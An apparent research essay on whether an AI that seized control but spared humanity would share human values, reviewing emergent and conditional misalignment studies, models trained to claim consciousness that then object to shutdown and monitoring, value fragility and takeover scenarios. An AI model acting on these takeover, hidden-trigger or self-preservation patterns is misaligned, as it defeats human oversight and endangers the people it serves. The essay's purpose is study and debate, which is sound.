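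This is good evidence for one part of the common-cause argument, that values which go together in the people and characters humans write about also go together in models trained on that writing. An AI that had picked up the character of a kind person would probably have picked up that person's love of company and conversation too. But fiction also has tyrants who love their dogs and kind people who don't care about art. If an AI's values follow the patterns in human writing, they will include these combinations as well.

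The bundles are also looser than the phrase "broadly misaligned" suggests. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm did reduce its accuracy. When they retrained a misaligned coding model, about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. Good conduct therefore spreads too, but the health advice improved the model's general behavior more than its coding, and it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

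### Teaching one trait without the others

Developers can separate a model's values to some extent, which counts against the strongest form of the bundle view. Tan and colleagues do this by starting each training example with an instruction that asks for the trait they want to keep out of the model. In a toy case, they trained a model on examples written in Spanish and in capital letters, each preceded by an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, the model learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Presumably the instruction already accounted for the malice, so training put less pressure on the model's general character to change.

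Simpler methods can also limit broad misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data does this while the model still learns the narrow bad task. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or promote dangerous sports. Their training data also included ordinary chat, and only one of the six became noticeably misaligned in general, giving misaligned answers 18 percent of the time. Taken at face value, these results favour the view that values are separable.

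However, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such methods often hide the bundle without breaking it up. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but it did so 25 percent of the time when asked to answer in a format that resembled the code examples. Another model, trained on recipes of which a fifth were poisonous fish dishes, gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip. Adding 10,000 examples of good conduct after the insecure code didn't fully remove the problem, and GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the code was also misaligned when the questions contained suitable cues.

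Narrow badness also seems to be harder to learn than general badness. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, to see whether any would make it less misaligned elsewhere while it learned the advice equally well. None did, but they tested only one model and one set of examples.

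Values in current models come bundled by default, though developers can partly separate them with effort. If what Dubiński and colleagues found is also true of good traits, an AI might be kind only in situations that resemble the conversations in which developers rewarded kindness. Survivors on Earth after a takeover would still ask the AI for things, so it might go on treating them kindly. That kindness might not extend to how it runs a factory ten million light years away, where nothing would resemble a conversation with a user.

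### Whether compassion spreads

Survivors would learn more from experiments on good traits, but few exist. The most relevant is in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 2,700 invented documents, such as grant proposals and policy memos, in which attention to animal welfare leads to good results. The documents never mentioned compassion for humans. For comparison, they trained another copy on documents about urban density, a topic with similar political associations.

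The model trained on animal welfare scored 55.7 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, against 44.8 percent for the other model. It also showed more compassion toward people, for instance when answering a parent who asked how to treat a transgender child. The difference in human compassion was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), and it persisted after a little ordinary training in answering questions (p = 0.009). But the test had only about 15 questions, both models sometimes produced gibberish, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not correct for the many comparisons they made. I therefore consider this weak evidence for the bundle view, though it addresses the right question.

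The rest of their results are mixed. Greater compassion did not significantly change the model's scores on standard tests of power-seeking and of willingness to accept correction. On questions they wrote themselves, the model deferred less to users and was more reluctant to give up its compassion for greater ability. An AI like that might be kinder and harder to control, which is roughly the combination that a merciful takeover requires.

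*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested a small model that researchers had trained to be compassionate toward animals. Further training in general helpfulness eroded that compassion more than training in coding did, and weakened the model's English-language moral reasoning about other matters. This is weak evidence that values come as a bundle, since it comes from one model and one set of documents.

Ordinary models, however, often don't extend their concern for people to animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that language models are good at recognising statements that discriminate against animals but often judge them morally acceptable, especially when they are about farm animals. This is probably because people often judge the same way. Models therefore seem to learn a human pattern of concern, including its gaps, rather than a general principle of caring about whatever can suffer. That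 supports the idea that a model's values have a common cause in human text, but it counts against the hope that care for one kind of being extends to all others.

A model's values about itself may form their own bundle. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models also expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy, none of which appeared in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two openly available models. All of them still cooperated on practical tasks, so their concern for themselves had increased without an obvious loss of concern for users. This favours separate bundles over a single bundle of all values.

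None of these experiments measured whether a model valued the existence of new happy beings. That value matters more to how an AI would use the galaxies than its treatment of foxes or teenagers does.

### Whether models have stable preferences at all

It makes sense to talk about a model's values only if its choices form some stable pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for one by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then tried to predict each model's choices by assigning every outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model prefers it.

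This worked better for larger models. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three options checked. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Capable models also had similar preferences, probably because they had learned from much the same text. This similarity fits the common-cause argument but makes it harder to test, because if every model has nearly the same values, nobody can see whether two values vary together.

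The preferences were only partly humane. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that it valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. If these were its real values, the same system would dislike coercion and have a low regard for some humans, which is weak evidence that values come separately.

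To calculate these rates of exchange, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives, or N units of anything else, with a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and the fit was often very good. So in these answers the models showed logarithmic returns. With this curve, going from one life to eight billion is worth as much as going from eight billion to 6.4 × 10¹⁹, because each step multiplies the number by eight billion. An AI with such a preference would get half the value of a vast population from Earth alone. But people also tend to answer questions about large numbers this way, and a model may only be imitating them.

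*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes that a model has one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young gave seven openly available models the same choices many times, including dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. They show that random errors around a single ranking can't explain how often such cycles occur. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicts the choices better.

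On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as though it had nearly five rankings and GPT-OSS 20B nearly four, while Gemma 4 31B had just one. If a model is a "parliament of thoughts", in the researchers' phrase, one ranking might decide how an AI treats people and another what it builds in space. This would favour the separate view, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had about four rankings when it compared the decay rates of radioactive isotopes, which have only one correct order, so some of the variety must come from ignorance or guessing. The models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that inconsistency decreased as models grew.

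Even a consistent preference may have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven recent models' preferences about political policies and about whose lives to save, by religion, country or animal species. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

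Judges who didn't know which work was done for the preferred outcome favoured it only 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance. If the models had wanted the outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they preferred. They were able to do better, since a plain instruction to make an effort produced the better work in 76.8 percent of comparisons. Work for a sponsor with a clearly harmful cause was worse, winning only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no cause. Some values therefore did affect the models' conduct, presumably ones that developers had trained in on purpose.

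This is a serious problem for anyone who would infer an AI's goals from its answers to a questionnaire, whichever view of values they hold. The models may still have goals, since a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for causes she likes and causes she merely tolerates. But the result suggests that an AI's opinion about whose lives matter may be quite separate from whatever drives its large projects. Sparing humanity would be better evidence of its goals than a stated opinion, because the AI would have to change its plans to do it.

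### From today's models to an AI that has taken over

The experiments measure what models say over a few minutes and do in small tasks. An AI that had taken over could reconsider its values for as long as it liked. If kindness and a love of music go together in a model only because they go together in human characters, the AI could notice that neither requires the other and keep just one. Reflection could also strengthen the bundle, if the AI decided that its values all followed from some principle, such as concern for anything that can feel. Nobody has observed an AI of this kind reflecting, so whether reflection would weaken or strengthen the bundle is a guess.

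Values that had always led to the same behaviour could also lead to different behaviour once an AI has more options. Suppose one AI wants people to enjoy music, and another wants music to exist. As assistants, both help users write songs, and no test that involves users is likely to distinguish them. Given control of a galaxy, the first would fill it with listeners, and the second would fill it with recordings that nobody hears.

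Further training is a more immediate problem. The model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained on documents scored 76.8 percent on the animal test, but only 47.9 percent after further training on just 2,500 unrelated examples. The builders of a powerful AI would train it on far more examples, many of them meant to make it effective at long tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also observe that most writing about superintelligence concerns AIs that turn against people. If an AI came to think of itself as a superintelligence instead of a chatbot, it might draw a different character from its training text.

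The takeover is also evidence about the AI's values. Emergent misalignment suggests that a model which does one seriously bad thing will probably do others. Seizing the world is seriously bad, so on the strictest version of the bundle view, an AI that did it would not care about people either. If people were nevertheless alive because the AI cared about them, either its care for people was separate from its other values, or it had the character of a merciful conqueror rather than a helpful assistant.

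### Human concern for animals and for other people

Humans offer some evidence that language models can't provide, because humans have reflected on their values and gained great power over other species. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) introduced a questionnaire to measure speciesism, the belief that a being's moral worth depends on its species. People's scores were stable over four weeks and predicted their food choices and how much they would give to help animals. People with high scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, and to be more comfortable with some groups dominating others.

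Concern for animals and concern for disadvantaged people therefore go together to some extent, which moderately supports the bundle view. But the correlation leaves room for many exceptions. If it were, say, 0.3, one kind of concern would account for only 9 percent of the variation in the other, and people much kinder to animals than average would, on average, be only slightly kinder to people than others are. Both kinds of concern are also attitudes to beings that already exist, so they don't show what a person would create.

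Nazi Germany is the best-known exception. In November 1933, its government passed an animal protection law that banned needless cruelty and restricted experiments on living animals. The government was already persecuting Jews, and it later murdered about six million of them. Its concern for animals was partly a pretext. A law it passed that April required butchers to stun animals before killing them, which in effect banned kosher slaughter. But the November law went well beyond what persecution required, and some of the officials behind it seem to have been sincere.

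Nazi Germany's animal protection laws don't refute a tendency found among thousands of people, because they are a single case and a government is not a single mind. The example is still uncomfortable, because survivors of an AI takeover would be in the position of the animals. German law protected dogs in 1934, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude from this that the people with absolute power over them were kind.

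### A more direct experiment

Researchers could extend the method of Brazilek and Tidmarsh to test the inference that survivors would want to make. One version would run as follows:

1. Train about a hundred copies of several small models on documents in which AIs protect people who already exist. Vary the number of documents from copy to copy, and leave out friendship, beauty, animals and the creation of new beings. Train further copies on an unrelated topic for comparison.
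2. Give the copies different amounts of ordinary training afterwards, so that their care for people wears off to different degrees.
3. Measure the care that remains by choices in which protecting people uses up something the model needs for its task.
4. Put each copy in charge of a long simulated project with no people in it and a large surplus of energy. Record whether it uses the surplus for more output, for new minds with good lives, for art or for nothing.
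5. Check whether the copies that kept more care for people also made better use of the surplus, after allowing for differences in general ability.

With about 85 copies, such an experiment would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Allowing for ability matters because Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that almost any training raised their base model's scores just by making it better at answering questions. The project should also look nothing like a conversation, or the experiment might detect only the kind of conditional good behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues warn about.

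Another group of copies could learn to seize control of the simulation from its human operators while keeping them alive. If copies that cared more about people tended to use the surplus better in the other groups but not in this one, the two values would not come as a bundle in AIs that take control and spare people, which is the one case that matters to survivors.

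## Whether partly humanlike values would make the rest of the universe good

If values do come as a bundle, an AI that spares people because it cares about them probably shares some of their other values too, such as curiosity or a taste for beauty. Survivors might then expect the rest of the universe to turn out at least partly good. Whether they would be right depends on how quickly a future loses worth as the values shaping it diverge from human ones. If an AI with nine-tenths of human values would produce nine-tenths of the possible worth, a partly humanlike AI is very good news. But an AI with nine-tenths of human values might produce almost nothing of worth, or something worse than nothing if the missing tenth is what keeps people from cruelty.

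### How one missing value could empty the future

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He would still be happy with a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks such a civilization would arise only if whoever was in charge wanted it, and that wanting it is a human value.

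Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but didn't mind repetition would work out the best possible experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. He also imagines a mind that has every human value except a concern for conscious experience. Its discoveries would be real, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

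*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares the loss of one value to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. This comparison assumes its conclusion, because similar phone numbers belong to unrelated people. A cook who gets nine of ten ingredients right usually makes something close to the intended soup, though not if the missing ingredient is essential, as water is.

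Yudkowsky claims only that some losses would be fatal. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, has pointed out that his examples are unusual ways for values to differ slightly from human ones. Each removes one value completely and leaves the others intact. An AI that learned its values from examples might instead get all of them a little wrong. It might, say, tire of repetition somewhat later than a person would, which would do little harm.

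Some readers also doubt that an AI would lack boredom. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, and that most minds would explore only as much as was efficient, then stick with the best thing they had found. One commenter objects that new information helps with almost any goal, and predicts that books about the career of a paperclip-making AI would be more interesting than all the books written so far. Another complains that Yudkowsky never answers the argument that creatures without boredom would lose out to rivals. But an AI that had finished exploring and had no rivals would no longer find novelty useful, and it might be in that position for nearly all of the future.

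How closely an AI's values must match human ones also depends on how hard it pursues them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that slightly different values often recommend much the same behaviour until somebody pursues them to extremes. People who want the average life to be as good as possible and people who want the largest total of welfare would both build hospitals. With a galaxy's resources, the first group might make a few blissful minds and the second might make trillions of contented ones. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* presents a mathematical model in which developers align an AI once, before releasing it, using a test that guarantees its values resemble human ones to some degree. The danger depends both on how strict the test is and on what humans value. Whether an AI spares humanity is also a test of resemblance, but a lax one, because many different sets of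 values would lead an AI to do so.

### Some human values, or all of them faintly

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between an AI that has some human values and one that has all of them at low weight. People who hope for a small share of the future usually have the low-weight AI in mind. Once it had satisfied its stronger preferences, its weak human values would determine what it did with whatever was left, and it would use that as well as people could wish. An AI with only some human values might follow them in everything it did and still make nothing that people would think worth having.

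Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a low-weight AI has the full set of human values and devotes a millionth of its resources to them, or 4,000 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies. Suppose that a partial AI has nine of ten equally important human values, has no other goals, and uses all 4 billion galaxies. If the worth of a future is the sum of ten parts, the partial AI achieves 90 percent of the maximum, which is 900,000 times as much as the low-weight AI. But worth might instead be a product,

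W = v₁ × v₂ × ... × v₁₀,

where each v runs from 0, if that value is wholly absent, to 1, if it is fully present. Then one zero makes the whole product zero, and the 4,000 galaxies are worth more than the 4 billion.

Neither adding nor multiplying seems right for every value. A world without music is poorer, but its friendships are still worth having, so music and friendship seem to add. Consciousness seems to multiply, because on most views nothing that happens in a galaxy matters if nobody there can feel anything. Yudkowsky picked his examples from the values that multiply, and there may not be many of these. Survivors would therefore care more about whether their AI had those values than about how many human values it had.

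William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in their *Better Futures* essays (2025) that a future close to the best possible is a narrow target, partly because its value may be the product of several factors. A single moral mistake, for instance about how to treat digital minds, could then remove most of the value that a rich, free and peaceful society might have achieved. If ten values multiply in this way, an AI that realised each to 90 percent would get about 35 percent of the maximum, and one that realised each to 50 percent would get about 0.1 percent. But people who kept control of their AIs might also fall far short of the best future, so what a partly humanlike AI would do with the galaxies should be compared with what those people would actually have done.

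Good values may be a small fraction of all possible values without being hard to reach through training. A forum commenter points out that almost every possible setting of a neural network would fail to produce grammatical sentences, yet training reliably finds settings that produce them. This is a good answer to arguments that rest only on the number of ways to go wrong. But developers can correct bad grammar because it shows up in training, and a bad plan for a distant galaxy would not show up there.

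An AI could also acquire the full set of human values without learning them one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be possible in principle to give an AI a goal defined by whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, though they don't believe current methods can achieve this. Kindness to weak agents resembles a faint version of such a goal. An AI that wanted existing people to get what they wanted would not need its own sense of novelty or beauty, because people would supply theirs. If it asked them what they would like done with a few thousand galaxies, and did it, those galaxies might turn out very well. But if it considered only their wishes about their own lives on Earth, its kindness would make no difference anywhere else.

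### Care that other preferences distort

Even if an AI cared faintly about humans for their own sake, its other preferences could change how it acted on that care. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. They doubt that the AI would simply set aside a share of the universe for this preference and use it well. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably edit them to better suit its other preferences, just as conservationists might rid nature of its parasites.

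A preference for people to get what they want can also mean many different things. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including someone's eventual wish for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart so that they could ruin only their own lives. It might help people act on spite as readily as on love. Or it might count all animals as people, almost equally, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how many ways an AI could care a little, not as forecasts.

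Another of their examples resembles the situation survivors would be in. An AI develops one drive rather like curiosity and another rather like a conservationist's love of nature, and observers remark on how humane it is becoming. When it grows powerful, it pursues its odd version of curiosity on a vast scale, without any consciousness, and keeps humanity in a form edited to its liking. It has spared people and shares recognisable values with them, but nobody in the rest of the universe enjoys anything.

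Distortion would probably be worse in other galaxies than on Earth. An AI that respected people's wishes could consult them before changing them, as Christiano expects a kind agent to do, but it couldn't consult beings it had yet to create. It would decide what they were like, and a slight preference for grateful or agreeable company could shape trillions of them.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the ending where the race to build AI continues has the AIs kill humanity and fill the solar system with their industry. They also breed humanlike creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in something like offices all day, reading reports of what the AIs are doing and enthusiastically approving of it. The AIs keep them because the creatures satisfy their drive for approval, the sort of drive that training on human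 feedback might leave behind. The creatures may well be happy, and it is hard to name anything wrong with a galaxy of them except that no human would have chosen it.

### Humanlike vices and suffering

The forum participant who asked Christiano why a slightly kind AI wouldn't also be slightly cruel, or slightly fond of power, thought death might be better than life under such an AI. For selfish reasons, the participant might prefer to be killed and take a chance on copies of themselves existing elsewhere in the multiverse. They also worried that Christiano's readers would imagine a small utopia in every future where a misaligned AI didn't kill everyone.

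Christiano replied that he had argued only against indifference, and that he found it entirely plausible that an AI would care about humans in ways that conflicted with their wishes. But he didn't think misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of extreme suffering, and he wasn't even sure the risk was higher with a misaligned AI than without one. Another participant thought spiteful threats made during a war between an AI and humanity might be a substantial source of suffering. Christiano expected any threats to be mainly a means to an end.

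Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related problem in a footnote. If an AI acquired its preferences from whatever concepts it met in human writing, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something inclined it towards things people speak of fondly. Human writing does contain that inclination, since people mostly write about torture to condemn it, but they also write about revenge with relish.

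Cruelty might also operate on a larger scale than kindness, because kindness towards beings that already exist is limited by their number, while a desire to make new victims suffer has no such limit. Suppose that an AI with logarithmic returns put a trillionth of its total weight on enjoying the suffering of others. Under the formula for dividing resources, it would devote 400 million stars to this. If it took equal delight in the happiness of others, it would devote another 400 million to that, which might offset the suffering for someone who thought that happiness and suffering counted equally. But if the AI's kindness consisted only in leaving existing people alone, it would create nothing to offset the suffering. Christiano's point that spite brings an AI no benefit in training matters here because it gives a reason to expect cruelty to be weaker than kindness, or absent.

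An AI could also cause suffering without any cruelty. A researcher who co-wrote a paper on risks of astronomical suffering explained how in a forum comment. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest thing that does. A superintelligence that built worker robots or software agents might make them capable of pain if this was the most efficient way to control them. If it had no reason to empathise with them, it could create vast populations that suffered as they worked. How many would suffer depends partly on how complex a process must be before it can feel pain, which nobody knows.

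The same comment suggests that an AI might care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs, and be indifferent to all other minds, including parts of its own software. This indifference could be one of its humanlike values, since most people treat farm animals in much this way and language models seem to have learned the attitude from them. Such an AI could be devoted to humanity and still mistreat nearly every other mind in the universe.

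Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that some slightly misaligned AIs could cause far more suffering than AIs with goals unrelated to human ones. An AI that wants paperclips has little use for minds except as workers. An AI that wants something like people will create a great many minds, and if its idea of a good life is slightly wrong, it could make them miserable while believing that all was well. This shows that partly humanlike values widen the range of outcomes in both directions, but not that they make the average outcome worse. The average would be worse only if mistakes about the good life produced misery more often than harmless oddity, or if misery counted for more than happiness of the same intensity, as many people believe it does.

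### Christiano's good successors

Christiano discussed what AIs would do with the rest of the universe more directly in a 2018 essay on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. He was very uncertain how good unaligned AIs would be. When pressed for a number, he guessed that their flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the expected value that humanity loses by failing to align them, though he thought further reflection could move this to zero or above 90 percent. His guess is 250,000 times the millionth that a commenter allowed for AIs that keep people happy but share none of their other values, but it was about unaligned AIs in general.

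Christiano warns against deciding the matter out of sympathy for AIs. Optimists tend to compare AIs to children, who will spread through the universe and make some strange art of their own. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some goal descended from profit. Companies may soon be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted them would look heartless. He therefore separates whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether it wants good things, since an AI might be conscious and deserve kindness, yet do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies.

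Christiano's case that some unaligned AIs would be good successors rests on an odd thought experiment, which he admits is impractical and rather crazy:

1. A civilization that doesn't know how to align an AI simulates the evolution of life on a planet like its own, until intelligent beings appear.
2. It tests whether these beings are "nice", meaning that in the same position they would hand their own world to simulated strangers rather than risk extinction.
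3. If they are, it shows them the real world and gives them control of it.
4. If every nice civilization does the same, each gives up one world and gains another, and all of them avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction.

The test in the second step keeps selfish civilizations from collecting worlds without giving any up. The new owners needn't share human tastes. Christiano doubts that their moral value would depend on fine details of their history, such as whether their planet was 10 percent smaller than Earth. He disagrees strongly with Yudkowsky here, since he thinks beings could differ from humans in a great many ways and still be worth trusting with the rest of the universe.

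A misaligned AI that spared humanity would have passed a much easier test than Christiano's. He asks whether beings would give up a world for the common good, whereas this AI would have taken everything except Earth. Its origins also resemble ours less than theirs do, because although it learned from our writing, it didn't evolve among other creatures it had to live with. Sparing humanity would still show some regard for beings with other goals.

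One commenter objected that a supposedly unaligned AI is morally valuable exactly when it is in fact aligned, whether or not anyone designed it that way. The disagreement is partly about words, because Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and an AI that isn't trying to do that could still have excellent values. Another comment sets a higher standard for a successor, because if valuable alien life would otherwise have settled some of the same galaxies, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that ended humanity and left the galaxies free.

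### Barnett's case for unaligned AIs

Barnett (2024) is more hopeful than Christiano. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he explains why he has no strong impartial preference for humans over AIs. He thinks that an AI civilization might use the galaxies about as well as people would have by the standard of total utilitarianism, even if it had killed everyone.

Barnett argues first that unaligned AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information the same way. Conscious AIs could enjoy reaching their goals, even if those goals seemed pointless to others. Barnett sees no great moral difference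 between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip.

He also expects aligned and unaligned AIs to learn from much the same human data. Unaligned AIs would therefore acquire human concepts of what is valuable, and probably preferences similar but not identical to human ones.

Finally, he doubts that humans would do especially well by the utilitarian standard. Few want to create more happy beings for those beings' own sake, and they most often create conscious creatures for food. They like to leave wild places alone, although data centres on the same land could support immense numbers of conscious AIs. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs that did the work were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs were more efficient, which would be much the same whoever was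 in charge. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI might make the future better or worse and is plausibly close to neutral.

Barnett's argument gives some hope that the rest of the universe would be good if a misaligned AI spared humanity, but it gives nearly as much hope if the AI kills everyone. His reasons for expecting an AI civilization to contain happy minds are that the AI was trained on human data and that consciousness arises easily, and both apply whether or not the AI spares humanity.

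### The replies to Barnett

One critic disagrees with Barnett about where value would come from, and expects nearly all of it to come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, because a computer designed to hold as much welfare as possible could hold far more than one that does useful work and happens to be conscious. On this view, what matters is how many resources AIs would devote to creating good lives and how good the results would be by our standards. The critic guesses that two minds that both tried to create good experiences might easily each rate the other's efforts at a hundredth of the value of their own, or less.

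Barnett replied that consumption is also a deliberate attempt to satisfy preferences, and that an AI that gives itself an intensely happy life adds as much welfare as one that gives that life to another. The critic agreed that the motive doesn't affect the value of the happiness, but thought there would be too few selfish beings. Ten billion people who thought only of their own pleasure would create nothing of value in almost all the galaxies. Selfish AIs might be more numerous, and Barnett suggested that a huge population of poorer AIs could have more total welfare than a small population of rich humans. But the critic expected current training to produce AIs that want particular outcomes rather than pleasant experiences for themselves. If so, an AI might convert a galaxy to its purposes without anyone enjoying the result.

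A second critic offered a toy model in which a million possible values fit human moral concepts. Humans have a random thousand of them, all equally strong, and one of the thousand is yours. An aligned AI would give your value a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI that drew its own thousand values at random would have a one in a thousand chance of including yours, so your value would get an expected weight of one in a million.

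If the AI in the same model copied half of its thousand values from humans and drew the rest at random, your value would have an even chance of being among those copied. Its expected weight would be about one in 2,000, which is 500 times what a wholly random AI would give it. The half-human AI would then be about half as good as an aligned one. But the model assumes that each value contributes separately and that the contributions add up. If values multiply instead, or if the random half includes cruelty, a half-human AI could be much worse than this.

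Barnett asked whether the second critic was equally worried about future generations, whose values will also differ from ours. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, so human values can change a great deal without AI. The critic answered that future people share much more of our background than an AI does, so their values should be closer to ours. Barnett also questioned whether the wish to create happy beings was as rare as the model assumed. Many civilizations might build pyramids because the shape is simple, and many kinds of conscious mind might similarly arrive at the simple idea of creating lots of good experiences. That seems possible, but having the idea is much easier than caring about it. Humans arrived at it long ago, but by Barnett's own account few act on it.

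### What would count as a good universe

Much of this disagreement comes from people judging the same universe by different standards. Yudkowsky judges a future by human values, including the ones people would come to hold as they learned and grew. A total utilitarian of the hedonistic kind counts only how good or bad experiences feel. A preference utilitarian counts how far beings get what they want, and Barnett remarks that on this view it shouldn't matter much whether they are conscious. The verdicts on some of the futures described above would be roughly as follows:

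| What fills the galaxies | What humans would want on reflection | Total happiness | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect experience, repeated for ever | Almost worthless | Close to the best possible | Good, if those having it want nothing else |
| Discoveries made by unconscious machines | Worth little or nothing | Worth nothing | Good, if unconscious preferences count |
| Paperclips made by contented workers | Worth something for the workers' sake | Good, but far below the maximum | Good |
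| Edited humans who approve of everything | Probably repellent | Good, if they are happy | Nearly perfect |

The fragility of value is therefore mostly a problem for the first standard. A hedonistic utilitarian would not mind if the AI lacked boredom, but would consider all value lost if it had no interest in consciousness. A preference utilitarian could approve of almost any universe full of satisfied agents. This standard may be too permissive, since an AI could score highly by creating beings who wanted only what they already had. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith thinks that pure preference utilitarianism fails in cases involving merely possible people, paperclip maximizers and, above all, sadists.

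Carlsmith also explains why an AI whose values are excellent by one of these standards might not spare anybody. A utilitarian with enough power would have much the same reason to kill people as a paperclip maximizer would, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure. He contrasts this with niceness, which gives some weight to what existing agents want even when that prevents a better arrangement of atoms. A forum writer has a similar worry about an AI that takes the widening of moral concern seriously. It might conclude that there could be beings who are to humans as humans are to animals, and that preserving humanity would mean preserving an inferior form of life. So the AI that would make the best use of the galaxies by a total utilitarian's standards could be one of the least likely to leave people alive.

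We could also judge an AI by whether it respects people's rights, rather than by how good it makes the universe. Carlsmith imagines a group of friendly, law-abiding people who are ordinary except that they spend all their money on paperclips. Most liberals would say that this is their own business, like collecting stamps or watching bad television. He stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will be like this. But the example separates the complaint that an AI violates people's rights from the complaint that it wastes the universe. If an AI left people free on Earth and filled empty galaxies with paperclips, a liberal might object to the takeover more than to the paperclips. The same liberal still wouldn't tolerate torture in a distant galaxy, just as they wouldn't tolerate it in a neighbour's home.

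If people judge by what humans would want on reflection, they must also decide which humans. Carlsmith points out that the theoretical case for fragility applies between people as well. If slightly different values, pursued hard enough, always lead to worthless futures, then most people's ideal universe would be worthless to most other people. Sharing the galaxies among many humans or many AIs wouldn't help anyone whose exact values were missing from the group. Barnett's first critic avoids this conclusion by expecting thoughtful humans to come to broadly similar views, and expects AIs to end up further away. But anyone who thinks a universe run by a decent stranger would be mostly good already accepts that values can differ somewhat from their own and still produce a good universe. They would still have to decide whether the values of an AI that seized the world and then spared its people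 were closer to the decent stranger's or to the paperclip maximizer's.

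## How far survival should change the estimate

Survivors of a takeover wouldn't have to pick one explanation for their survival and throw out the others. They could give each explanation a probability that ignores the fact that they are alive, and then work out how much that fact should change it. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the method:

P(H | S) = P(H) × P(S | H) / P(S).

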